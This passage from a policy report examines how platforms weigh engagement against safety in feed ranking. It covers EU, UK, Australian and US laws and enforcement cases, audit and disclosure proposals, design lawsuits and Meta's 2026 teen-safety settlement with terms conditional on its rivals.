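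Newer evidence from Pinterest supports part of the claim. For two months in 2025, the company tested a ranking that favoured posts people were likely to return to, with about 12 million users in each group. Clicks on revisited posts rose by 0.95–1.42%, and the gain was larger over seven days than on the same day, according to *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025). *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that, on Pinterest, saving posts predicts lasting use better than simple clicks do. Once the researchers adjusted for how many posts each person had seen, more clicking was associated with less lasting use.

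Pinterest's results suggest that a company can find signals that predict lasting use better than clicks do. They don't show that safer feeds keep users, because neither paper reports any measure of harm. The older results from YouTube and Facebook are still the best evidence on that question, but they concern low-quality posts more than dangerous ones.

### Why a company may still refuse

Even a change that pays off can look like a failure for months. Participants in the 2026 workshop said that a ranking change takes about a month to produce half of its eventual effect on the number of daily users. Suppose a safer ranking cuts time spent by 0.5% immediately, but people also start coming back more often, which eventually adds 0.8%. If half of that gain arrives in the first month, half of the rest in the second, and so on, then:

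- a two-week test ends with time spent still down by about 0.3%
- time spent passes its old level after about six weeks
- the company makes up all the time it lost after about three and a half months

The change eventually raises time spent by 0.3%, but it would fail a guardrail of 0.1% in the test and leave the team slightly behind at the end of the quarter. A longer test would show the gain, but large platforms run more than 10,000 experiments a year, typically for three days to three months, and can't extend them all.

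Competition makes waiting riskier. If a rival attracts some of the people who leave in the first weeks, the eventual gain might be only 0.4%, and the company would never recover its loss. Managers can't know in advance whether this will happen, and the rival may be changing its own feed at the same time.

Companies also have much better data on use than on what people think of their feeds. They record time spent for everyone, while few people answer surveys. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) describes a research team that built a news recommender and got very few replies to its weekly surveys, even though it kept them short. To measure a change in the share of satisfied users to within half a percentage point, a company needs about 77,000 answers in each group it compares if roughly half are satisfied. According to a Facebook document, measures of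 users' sentiment were "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". When a company considers a change that would reduce time spent but improve satisfaction, it will usually know the loss precisely and have to guess at the gain.

Some ranking improvements don't require a company to accept less engagement now in the hope of a later gain. Facebook lost no detectable activity when it stopped giving extra weight to angry reactions, and five platforms at the 2024 workshop already used survey predictions in some form. Companies have good reason to make such changes even when they compete fiercely for users. Other changes, such as strongly demoting posts that come close to breaking the rules, are harder because they are certain to reduce engagement at first, and the company has to judge whether it will gain anything later.

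### Harms that these methods miss

Better ranking does little to reduce harmful contact, but platforms have had some success with narrower measures. One platform told the 2024 workshop that it was possible to reduce teenagers' unwanted contact with strangers, but quite difficult to raise general wellbeing.

Ratings of single posts also miss harm that comes from repetition, such as a long run of sad videos. A ranking has to consider the whole sequence to prevent this, as TikTok's change to break up clusters did. YouTube has instead tried to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the 5% of users who see the most of it, regardless of how the average across users changes.

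Compulsive use of harmless videos is the hardest problem for these methods to address. A viewer who watches tyre repairs until three in the morning may say that each video was worth their time. The videos are well made and appeal to supporters of both parties, so all of these methods would leave them at the top of the feed. Ranking for long-term retention could make the problem worse, because a person who comes back every night counts as a success. Facebook's notification test is ambiguous in the same way, since people who got fewer notifications eventually spent more time on the app.

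A newest-first feed from friends eventually runs out, and it reduces the time people spend. A platform could also ask people at the start of a visit whether they had stayed longer than they meant to last time, and use the answers to decide when to stop recommending videos. Some platforms already ask this. But this change is meant to shorten visits, so a test of it would show less time spent however much the ranking improved.

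## Laws that bind all platforms, and outside checks on ranking

A company that adopts a feed designed to shorten visits may lose some of its users' time to rivals that don't. A law can remove this disadvantage by requiring every company to make the same change at once.

### What a common rule does to the cost of safety

In the first of the two-platform games, a law against the engaging feed raises each company's profit from 9 to 10. The companies can't easily agree to drop the feed on their own, because either could break the agreement, and antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree on.

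If the law binds only platform A, A earns 7 while B earns 12. Users may gain little, since those who leave A move to B's engaging feed.

Coverage matters in the same way for the earlier penalty that cut time spent by 0.5%, with six of every ten lost minutes going to other apps:

| Rivals under the same rule | Time the platform loses |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5% |
| Those that would have gained half of the shifted minutes | 0.35% |
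| All | 0.2% |

The company loses the remaining 0.2% even when the rule covers every rival. Each company would still earn more by quietly ignoring the rule, so somebody has to check that they follow it.

Rules that bind all platforms are most useful against harms that users can't see or don't connect with a particular app, since competition does little to reduce those.

A law should therefore bind all the close competitors, reach the ranking itself, and let someone outside the company verify compliance. Four laws that have passed do this to very different degrees:

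| Law | Close competitors | Ranking | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Covers all the largest | General duty to reduce risks | Yearly audits, access for researchers |
| UK Online Safety Act | Covers them | Specific measures for children's feeds | Regulator can demand data and tests |
| Australia's under-16 account ban | Covers ten named platforms | Doesn't reach it | Regulator collects account numbers |
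| California's feed law | Covers them within the state | Restricts personalised feeds for minors | Few |

### The Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts its heaviest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat and X are all above that threshold, so someone who leaves one of them will often move to another with the same duties. The DSA's duty to protect minors applies more broadly, but micro and small firms are exempt (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*).

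The exemptions respond to the reasonable objection that an audit or a long risk report burdens a newcomer much more than it burdens Meta. But they also let a new app grow by offering a feed that its larger rivals can't. One compromise would be to apply simple product rules to everyone, such as no autoplay for children, and require audits only from the largest companies.

Article 34 of the DSA requires the large platforms to assess "systemic risks" every year, including serious harm to people's physical and mental wellbeing, and to consider how their recommenders contribute. Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks through reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. These duties cover ranking but don't specify how much weight to put on comments or how large a ranking penalty to apply. The company proposes its own measures, and the European Commission, which enforces these duties,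 can object.

Article 38 of the DSA requires each large platform to offer at least one version of its feed that doesn't use profiling. In October 2025, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to preserve Dutch users' choice of feed. Facebook and Instagram had returned people to the personalised feed when they closed the app or moved to another section. Meta said it would appeal. Even a lasting choice will protect few people if only a few percent of users ever change their ranking settings.

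In July 2025, the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors. They recommend private accounts by default and recommenders that are less likely to show children harmful material. KGI, a technology policy institute at Georgetown University, welcomed the advice to rely more on what young users explicitly say they want than on engagement. But it wanted the guidelines to require ranking for "long-term user value", meaning outcomes that match what people want for themselves on reflection. It also asked the Commission to explain how platforms can ensure that children's feedback changes what they see.

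### The cases against TikTok and Meta

In 2026 the Commission turned these general duties into specific demands about feeds. It announced the first in February (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026) and a similar set for Meta in July (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). The third announcement, on November 6 (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, 2026), concerned "rabbit holes", in which TikTok recommends one video after another on subjects such as sadness, isolation and body image.

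| Platform | Alleged problem | Changes the Commission wants |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok (February) | Addictive design | Phase out infinite scroll, add effective breaks (including at night), adapt the recommender |
| Instagram and Facebook (July) | Addictive design | Turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add effective breaks, make the recommender "less engagement-oriented" |
| TikTok (November) | Rabbit holes | Change how the feed prioritises recommendations |

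*EU flags TikTok’s algorithm for amplifying mental health and body image risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports the November demand. The Commission is also investigating rabbit holes on Facebook and Instagram.

The Commission is asking TikTok and Meta for much the same changes, so neither has to fear that the other will keep a more absorbing feed. YouTube competes with both for users' time but isn't a party to these cases. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, points out that the same duties apply to other large platforms with similar feeds. If the Commission doesn't pursue those platforms too, TikTok and Meta could lose users' time to YouTube.

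The Commission found that both companies' tools for limiting screen time are too easy to dismiss. That fits TikTok's own test, in which its 60-minute prompt barely changed how long teenagers used the app. The Commission also said both had ignored evidence about how long minors use their apps at night.

Both companies reject the findings. TikTok called the February findings "a categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). Meta said the July findings "don't accurately take into account the significant steps we've taken to protect teens", in a statement carried by BHRRC, a business and human rights organisation.

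All three sets of findings are preliminary, and none of the cases appears to have reached a final decision. The companies can inspect the Commission's files and reply before it decides. The Commission opened the Meta case in May 2024 and took nearly 26 months to reach preliminary findings.

The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual revenue. ByteDance reportedly hoped for as much as $186 billion in revenue in 2025, which would make its maximum fine about $11 billion. But a long case reduces the deterrent. Suppose a company gets a fifth of its revenue from the EU, and a safer feed would cut that fifth by 5%. Ignoring the law then saves the company 1% of its worldwide revenue each year. If the case lasts four years and the company sees a 50% chance of the maximum fine, it expects to save 4% of a year's worldwide revenue and lose 3%. Once the Commission has made a final decision, it can add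 daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily revenue, far more than the 1% the company saves, so in this example the law changes the company's behaviour only after the four years.

Whether the DSA supports these demands is also disputed. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the Meta findings contestable and their importance mainly strategic and symbolic. The DSA's binding provisions never mention addictive design. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), the term first appears in the operative part of an EU legislative text in two proposals from autumn 2026. The Commission has therefore had to argue that addictive design falls under the general duty to reduce risks to wellbeing. That is a natural reading, but a court could accept it and still find that the Commission can't insist on a particular remedy, such as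 ending infinite scroll.

Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, uses Amnesty International research to argue that Europe needs binding design rules as well as cases against individual companies. Binding rules would also be fairer to competing platforms, because they would take effect for all of them on the same day.

### Two new European proposals

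The Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on November 11, 2026. It would cover every business that sells to consumers, so a small newcomer couldn't gain users with features forbidden to larger rivals. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports that the Commission could itself investigate widespread violations and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide revenue. The rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken positions.

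Consumer law normally protects people when they decide to buy something, so it fits badly with a free feed. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) notes that the proposed Act makes clear that continuing to use a service is also a protected decision. A regulator could then object to a feature that manipulates someone into watching another video, even if they spend nothing. The Commission estimates that the proposed measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time.

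According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, however, the new law's main remedy for addictive features is to let users turn them off. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that this still leaves too much to users. Hardly anyone hid like counts until Meta made hiding them the default, which supports the objection. The law seems to require less of platforms here than the Commission is already asking of Meta, which is to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default.

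The EU KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed on September 17, goes much further for children. According to Xinhua's *EU proposes social media ban for children under 13* (2026), it would:

- bar children under 13 from social media
- give those aged 13 to 15 only limited accounts, linked to a parent's and capped at an hour a day
- restrict infinite scrolling, some reward features and notifications during sleeping hours for minors
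- require very large platforms to prove that their services are safe for children

The EU KIDS Act would also require recommenders to stop using implicit engagement signals for minors, meaning things a child reveals without intending to, such as by pausing on a video (Rijo, 2026, *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts*). This would limit what the ranking can learn. A European Parliament committee has called for a broader ban on engagement-based recommenders for minors (SCL, *European Parliament committee calls for new EU measures*).

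The one-hour daily cap seems to apply to each service separately. In Ichihashi and Kim's model of addictive apps, this kind of limit stops apps from competing for users' time. But a child with three apps could still spend three hours a day on them.

Large platforms would have to submit plans for an independent audit before introducing relevant features. If this rule had applied when Instagram launched Reels, Meta would have had to show that its safeguards worked on the new format, and to wait while TikTok's existing format kept running. A rule that applies equally to all large platforms can therefore still favour the platform that launched first.

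### Britain's codes and Australia's ban

The UK's Online Safety Act is more specific about ranking than the other laws in force. Under codes that took effect in July 2025, platforms that pose enough risk must keep content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders out of children's feeds. They must also give less prominence to other harmful material, including stunts that are highly likely to cause serious injury. If a clip of someone jumping off a garage roof meets that description, the platform must demote it for children and can no longer decide entirely for itself how far to demote it. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine companies up to 10% of worldwide revenue.

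A separate set of codes covers harmful contact. Under these codes, for example, platforms at risk of grooming should not suggest children's accounts to strangers. The codes do much less about compulsive use of harmless videos. They don't specify how far a platform must demote a dangerous stunt, so a company could technically comply by demoting it too little to matter. Ofcom can demand internal data and require a company to run tests of its systems while officials watch, which should be enough to detect this. Its early fines under the Act went to much smaller services, such as the message board 4chan, so they provide little evidence of whether the largest feeds comply.

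Since December 10, 2025, Australia has banned under-16s from having accounts on ten platforms: Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, Snapchat, YouTube, X, Reddit, Twitch and Kick. Companies face fines of up to A$49.5 million if they don't take reasonable steps to keep these children off their platforms. The ban covers the main competing platforms, but it doesn't affect ranking for people who are still allowed to use them.

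In January 2026 Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, said the platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. That is roughly two for every Australian of the ages most affected, which suggests the companies took the ban seriously. But some of those accounts were probably inactive or duplicates, and the figure doesn't show how many children opened new accounts or had claimed to be older from the start. Such children may be worse off than before, since the app treats them as adults, without the protections it gives teenagers.

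Downloads of alternatives such as Lemon8, another ByteDance app, and the photo-sharing app Yope also rose around the start of the ban, but eSafety said in January that use hadn't risen in the same way. Children may have tried them and found none of their friends there. But a month is too short to tell, and a group of friends could still move together. Children can still use WhatsApp and Discord, and can watch YouTube without an account. YouTube has argued that the ban makes children less safe, because its parental controls work only when a child is signed in.

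*European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law* (Smalley, 2026) lists Spain, France, China, Turkey and the UK among other countries that have or plan similar bans. The UK's ban would apply to under-16s, according to *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act* (LaCasse).

All these laws depend on telling who is a child, which usually means checking adults too. Platforms can ask for an identity document, estimate age from a face, or infer it from behaviour. Each method reveals something private, and documents can leak. In 2025 Discord said a breach at a contractor might have exposed photos of identity documents from about 70,000 users, collected mainly to settle disputes about age.

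The EU's answer is an app that proves someone's age without keeping their documents or biometric data. If it works as described, it removes much of the risk, but people can still get around age checks. When British age checks began, Proton, which sells software that makes a phone appear to be in another country, reported that hourly sign-ups from the UK had risen more than 1,400%. Many of these sign-ups were probably from adults avoiding checks on pornography sites.

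If safer settings were the default for everyone, platforms would not need to know users' ages. Infinite scroll, for example, could be off until a user turns it on, which would take adults who like it a few seconds.

### Congress and the duty of care

The US House of Representatives passed the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act on June 29, 2026, by 267 votes to 117, 11 votes more than the two-thirds majority required under the procedure it used. According to *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (Stanciuc, 2026), the bill would require the strongest privacy and safety settings by default for minors, more parental controls, and changes to features that keep young people scrolling. It would also block private messaging for under-13s.

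The House left out a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to users. The Senate's Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) has one. Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) compares the harms that each bill covers:

| | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Company must | Have reasonable policies and procedures | Meet a duty of care |
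| Harms include | Threats of violence, sexual exploitation, drugs, gambling, deceptive financial practices | Eating disorders, compulsive use, depression and anxiety |

The House list mostly covers dangerous people and illegal goods, while the Senate added the harms that ranking for engagement is most likely to worsen. A platform could meet the House standard for all five harms on its list and still rank a 13-year-old's feed purely for watch time, but that ranking could itself breach the duty under the Senate bill.

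Senator Marsha Blackburn, KOSA's sponsor, says that without a duty of care companies will keep putting profit before children's safety. Senator Maria Cantwell argued that the House bill would let companies win dismissal of lawsuits like those they had lost in New Mexico and California. The House bill does let states keep or pass stricter laws.

The Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved KOSA on August 5 (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). The committee advanced three other bills that day, and several senators called the House package "toothless" (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). The two chambers still had to settle their differences, and neither bill appears to have become law since.

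Critics of the duty of care say it would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. They worry that a company can't know in advance which posts will contribute to a teenager's depression, so it may suppress anything sad, including posts that help. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, says the House bill is an improvement but still treats legal speech as inherently harmful.

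That objection is strong against a duty that depends on what posts are about, but weaker against rules about autoplay, night-time notifications or the use of watch time, which apply to posts on any subject. Lawmakers could keep the duty of care and reduce this risk by tying the duty to these design choices.

### State limits on personalised feeds

Several states have tried to regulate feeds directly. California passed a law in 2024 that bars platforms from showing minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. New York passed a similar law the same year, and its attorney general proposed detailed rules in September 2025. Both laws restrict feeds that select posts using data about the user, so they would normally allow a feed of accounts a teenager has chosen to follow.

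Such a feed may show teenagers more posts from untrustworthy sources, as newest-first feeds did in the 2020 experiments. A company can avoid some of this by keeping penalties that apply to a post equally for every viewer, because these don't need the viewer's data.

The companies' main defence is that ranking is a form of speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a platform engages in protected expression when it selects and orders posts according to its own standards. But it did not decide whether the same protection covers an algorithm that responds only to how users behave, without regard to any independent standard for content. A feed that ranks purely for engagement comes close to that description. Courts may therefore give less protection to engagement ranking, which most needs limits, than to a feed with many penalties based on the company's views about what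 is harmful.

A federal appeals court relied on this distinction in September 2025, when it allowed California to enforce most of its law. The judges said that whether a feed is expressive depends on how it works, so NetChoice couldn't challenge the restriction on behalf of all its members. They blocked a rule requiring platforms to hide like counts from minors by default. Meta, Google and TikTok sued separately that November over their own feeds. In Utah, by contrast, a federal judge in 2024 blocked a law that would have turned off autoplay and endless scrolling for minors, finding that it singled out social media because of the kind of speech it carries.

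California's law is weak on verification. A judge blocked its requirement that companies publish how many minors use their services, and the law has no audit system comparable to Europe's. It also protects only children in California. Rivals face the same limit there, however, so no company loses teenagers' time to another by complying.

### Audits that measure outcomes

A rule about autoplay is easy to check, because anyone can open the app and see whether the next video starts, but a rule about ranking is harder to check. To test whether a platform has stopped using watch time for minors, an inspector could create pairs of accounts that follow the same people and press the same buttons, then linger on diet videos with one account and scroll past them with the other. If the two feeds differ by more than chance would explain, the company is still using watch time.

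The DSA requires the large platforms to have an independent audit every year, but the platforms choose and pay the auditors. Deciding what to measure is a more basic difficulty. Isola's analysis of TikTok's 2025 risk report shows that a detailed document can leave out the relevant measurements. TikTok describes its system for spacing out similar videos but doesn't say how much repetition it allows. It rates the remaining risk as medium, partly based on how many videos it has removed for breaking its rules on suicide and dangerous challenges.

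The number of videos TikTok removes can't show whether its system for spacing out videos works, because the videos it spaces out don't break the rules. TikTok also judges its user tools by how many people adopt them, without showing whether those people see fewer harmful sequences of videos. An auditor could therefore confirm every number in such a report without learning anything about what teenagers see.

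A better measure would count sequences. Suppose a teenager watches 20 videos in a session, from a feed where one in five videos is sad. If the order is random, 37% of sessions will contain at least five sad videos. Halving the share to one in ten would cut that to about 4% without changing the number of removals. TikTok has the data, because its reviewers counted such videos in Chase Nasca's feed. Its holdout would also have let it compare these sequences for people with and without the change that broke up clusters.

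### Opening the data and the experiments

Outside researchers can do some of this work if they can get the data. Article 40 of the DSA lets approved researchers request internal data to study systemic risks. The rules for these requests, which took effect in October 2025, mention A/B test results as data researchers may request. Companies can object that a request would expose trade secrets or weaken security, so researchers may still face a long dispute over the most useful data.

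Researchers have also had difficulty getting access to public posts. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made this access too burdensome. That December the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA, partly for obstructing researchers. None of the violations concerned which posts X allowed or how it ranked them, but American officials called the fine an attack on free speech.

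Laws could also require companies to disclose experiments routinely. Under a bill introduced in Minnesota in 2024, companies would have to disclose how product experiments on 1,000 or more users affected content that users consider low in quality or that breaks the platform's rules. In August 2026, two US senators asked TikTok similar questions in a letter, which the company was free to ignore.

Disclosure would have to include changes that a company rejected. In the earlier example of a penalty weakened to pass a guardrail, someone who saw only the approved version would conclude that the company had reduced harmful views by 4%. With both versions, they could see that it had rejected a 20% reduction to keep 12 seconds of use per person a day. Large platforms run too many experiments to report them all, so a sensible rule would cover only those that measure a safety change or affect many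 minors.

Publishing such results could help people who want to evade the penalties, and it could help competitors copy good ideas. Companies could give the details to a regulator and publish only the size of each trade-off. There is also a benefit for companies that want to be safer, because reliable disclosure would make it much easier to spot a rival that quietly weakens its penalties. (The settlement that Meta reached in August 2026 also uses an auditor.)

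A more serious risk is that companies will stop doing research that could embarrass them if they have to publish the results. In September 2025, current and former Meta employees told Congress that after Haugen's leak, the company's lawyers had screened and sometimes blocked research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta denied suppressing research. A rule that only requires companies to hand over the studies they have would reward those that do fewer. Companies could not avoid disclosure this way if the rule required them to take particular measurements, such as how often minors see long runs of distressing videos.

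Some decisions involve no experiment that a platform could disclose. If the engineer whom the BBC calls Tim is right, Meta's managers told his team to allow more borderline content. Outsiders learn of an instruction like that only if an insider reports it, and the law only partly protects insiders who do. Frances Haugen complained to the US financial regulator because federal law protects people who report that a company has misled investors. An engineer in Tim's position would have a weaker claim to that protection, since borderline content is legal and a company can allow more of it without lying to anyone.

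Contracts can silence former staff too. In March 2025 Meta obtained an arbitration order that stopped Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting her memoir criticising the company. The order was based on an agreement she had signed when she left. The Commission accepts anonymous tips about breaches of the DSA. Lawmakers could go further by protecting anyone who gives a regulator evidence of a risk to children, whether or not the company broke a law, and by making contracts that prevent such disclosures unenforceable. The regulator could keep trade secrets confidential and check the evidence against the company's own records, which a newspaper usually can't see.

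## Lawsuits and Meta's settlement conditional on its rivals

Families, school districts and state attorneys general can sue a company to make its unsafe feed expensive, without waiting for a new law. In 2026, juries began to find against platforms, and Meta settled with most US states on terms that get stricter if its rivals accept similar ones.

### Suing over design

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law from 1996, stops courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. A family whose child breaks a leg copying the roof jump will probably lose if they argue that Instagram should have taken the clip down. They may get further by arguing that Instagram designed its product carelessly, for instance by making it easy for a nine-year-old to open an account.

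This approach had an early success in 2021, in *Lemmon v. Snap*. Parents sued Snap after their sons died in a high-speed car crash. Shortly before the crash, one of the passengers had opened a Snapchat filter that displays the user's speed. A federal appeals court let the case go ahead because the parents' claim was about a filter Snap had built and didn't depend on anything a user had posted.

Ranking is harder to classify because the company designs it, but it works by showing people other users' posts. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia let a mother sue TikTok over the death of her ten-year-old daughter, who had tried a choking challenge that the feed recommended. The court treated the recommendation as TikTok's own speech. In 2025 an appeals court in Richmond took the opposite view in a case about extremist posts on Facebook. A company's liability for its ranking can therefore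 depend on which court hears the case.

The states that sued Meta mostly avoided this problem. Fortune's *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax* (2026) explains that they based their claims on the company's product design, business practices and alleged misrepresentations. The deception claims are especially useful to the states. If Meta told parents that Instagram was safe when its own research suggested otherwise, a jury can punish Meta for saying so without deciding how Instagram should rank posts.

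As a result, lawsuits put more pressure on companies to reduce some of the three kinds of harm than others. They can make compulsive use and harmful contact costly for companies, because features such as age checks and account suggestions contribute to both. They do much less about harmful posts, so a company deciding how heavily to demote the roof jump post faces little risk of a jury verdict against it.

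### What juries and judges have awarded

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the case of a young woman who said she had become hooked on their apps as a child. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's share of the total was 70% ($4.2 million) and YouTube's was 30% ($1.8 million). TikTok and Snap had settled with her in January, just before the trial (Atkins, 2026, *TikTok Cuts Deal As 1st Social Media Bellwether Trial Begins*).

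This case was a bellwether, a test case that helps both sides estimate what many similar cases are worth. Meta takes in $4.2 million in less than nine minutes at its third-quarter pace, but if 3,000 people each had an even chance of winning that amount from Meta, the company could expect to pay $6.3 billion.

The same month, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about how safe its apps were for children. The case was largely about adults who use the apps to find and exploit children. New Mexico's consumer law allows a penalty of up to $5,000 for each wilful violation, so the verdict implies at least 75,000 violations. In August, a court ordered Meta to pay for a $567 million fund to reduce the harm to young people in the state.

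The two New Mexico awards come to $942 million, or about $445 for each resident. Rob Lalka, a business professor at Tulane University, gave the same figure to Gioino (2026), in *Don't praise Meta 'for what the court orders them to do'*. *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* (Keller, 2026) reports that New Mexico has also won a $25 billion judgment against Meta in a separate case. Because that case was about data privacy, the judgment doesn't make an unsafe feed more expensive to run.

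Meta and Google said they would appeal the Los Angeles verdict, and Meta said it would also appeal the New Mexico verdict. No appeals court appears to have ruled on either yet. If an appeals court decides that Section 230 or the First Amendment protects these designs, thousands of pending claims will lose much of their value.

Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap settled the first federal test case brought by a school district in May, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2026). The next one, brought by Tucson Unified School District, is due for trial in January 2027. Florida is still suing Meta.

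### The price of an unsafe feed

In the first version of the two-platform game, a platform earns 2 more with the engaging feed than with the safer one, whatever its rival does. A penalty above 2 therefore makes the safer feed the best choice for both. With a penalty of 3, the profits become:

| | B safer | B engaging |
|---|---|---|
| A safer | 10, 10 | 7, 9 |
| A engaging | 9, 7 | 6, 6 |

Both platforms choose the safer feed, earn 10 each, and never pay the penalty.

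A company's choice depends on the penalty it expects. If an unsafe feed has a 5% chance of leading to a loss of 30, the expected penalty is only 1.5, which is too small to make the company switch to a safer feed. If leaked documents raise the chance to 10%, the expected penalty is 3, and the company switches. Companies can lower the chance by arguing that nobody can prove which app caused the harm. Jess Nall, a lawyer who defends technology companies, told Gioino that Meta has argued throughout the litigation that causation can't be proven because young people use several platforms.

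Delay also weakens the incentive. Harvard Gazette's *Will Meta settlement reduce physical, mental health risks for young users?* (2026) quotes a researcher who wrote in 2013 about how the "like" button could harm adolescents. If a company values each year's money 10% less than the previous year's, a penalty 13 years away matters about a quarter as much as an immediate one. The penalty would have to be nearly 8, instead of 2, to change the company's choice today.

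Paying for past harm doesn't change how a company balances engagement against safety unless it expects to pay again. Once Meta owes a fixed sum regardless of what it does next, the feed that was most profitable before is still the most profitable. The size of a settlement can therefore be a poor guide to how much it will change future feeds. That depends on the product changes the settlement requires and the threat of further lawsuits.

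A penalty that applies only to A, like a law that covers only A, cuts A's profit from 9 to 7 and raises B's from 9 to 12. Lawsuits tend to have this effect because they reach companies at different times. Meta faced trial in Oakland in August 2026, while the states' cases against its rivals were still at earlier stages.

### What Meta agreed to

Meta settled on August 26, in the second week of the Oakland trial, without admitting wrongdoing. The company had warned that damages could exceed $1.4 trillion, nearly its entire market value. A court might never have awarded close to that much, but even a 1.3% chance of such a loss would have an expected cost of $18 billion.

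The main agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Officials and Meta have given different totals for its value.

| Source of the figure | Guaranteed | Depends on rivals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota | $12.2 billion | $4.9 billion | $17.1 billion |
| District of Columbia | $12.1 billion | $5 billion | $17.1 billion |
| Meta | $12.7 billion | $5.3 billion | $18 billion |

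The Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026) gives a minimum and a maximum, so its middle figure is the difference between them. Texas's separate deal, for about $1 billion, explains most of the gap between the states' totals and Meta's. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) and AEI's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) both combine the two deals to reach about $18 billion. The best figures for the main agreement alone are $12.2 billion guaranteed and up to $17.1 billion in total.

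Nall said the money was payable over ten years. The maximum is about $1.7 billion a year, which Meta takes in every two and a half days.

According to the Alaska Department of Law's summary, the settlement limits minors to two hours a day on Instagram and Facebook combined, with compulsory pauses after 15 minutes of continuous use and again at 60 and 90 minutes. These limits last five years. Meta must also block teenagers from the apps at night until 6 a.m., mute notifications during school hours, and hide like counts. Parents can override those three settings, according to the Daily Journal's *Meta settlement could reshape social media addiction litigation*. The researcher in the Harvard interview thought the night block was well supported by evidence, because lost sleep is one of the main consequences of using these apps.

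The settlement changes little about how feeds are ranked. Meta must let teenagers switch to a newest-first feed that isn't personalised, but the engagement-based feed remains the default, and infinite scroll can stay. The Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI) objects that young people and their parents will have to seek out the safer option. Meta's internal data showed that some safety tools had been adopted by fewer than 2% of users and that less than 1% of young American users were under parental supervision. The time limit will probably protect far more teenagers than the feed option, because it applies to everyone Meta identifies as a minor.

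Much therefore depends on whether Meta can tell who is a minor. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Meta has a year to distinguish under-13s, teenagers and adults at specified levels of accuracy. It also describes the auditor, whom Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general must both approve. The auditor can examine raw data and internal documents, question staff, and take concerns straight to the committee. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must produce a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations are not binding.

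This is much better access than outside researchers usually get. But Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit for people who work on platform safety, said the states apparently have to keep the reports confidential. If so, parents couldn't use them to compare Instagram with TikTok.

### What TikTok, YouTube and Snap would have to do

The settlement has contingent terms, obligations that take effect only if named competitors accept comparable ones. The condition has two parts. TikTok, YouTube and Snap must be under "substantively equivalent obligations" to protect teenagers, and they must take on comparable payments. Bansal and Hendrix list three ways for a company to come under the obligations:

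- it signs a settlement, consent decree or similar commitment
- a state or federal law imposes equivalent duties on it
- it complies voluntarily and someone verifies this

It is less clear how a new law could meet the payment condition, because laws that set product rules don't normally order companies to pay the states billions of dollars.

In *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), Meta calls on TikTok and YouTube, but not Snap, to join. Minnesota, Alaska and Connecticut name Snapchat as well as the other two, and so do Bansal and Hendrix in their account of the settlement's text. Snap's agreement therefore appears to be part of the condition.

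Once the condition is met, Meta owes the extra $5 billion or so, lengthens the night block, and lowers the daily limit to 60 minutes on each of its apps. A teenager who uses only Instagram would go from two hours a day to one, but a teenager who divides their time evenly between Instagram and Facebook could still have two hours in total.

The condition may no longer hold if a new app with similar functions gains at least 5 million teenage users who spend at least 30 minutes a day on it, and keeps this up for four months. Under the settlement, a state that settles comparable claims with a rival on more favourable terms must also give Meta the same treatment. If Meta accepts stricter terms from one state, all the others get them within 30 days.

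### TikTok's deal with Alabama

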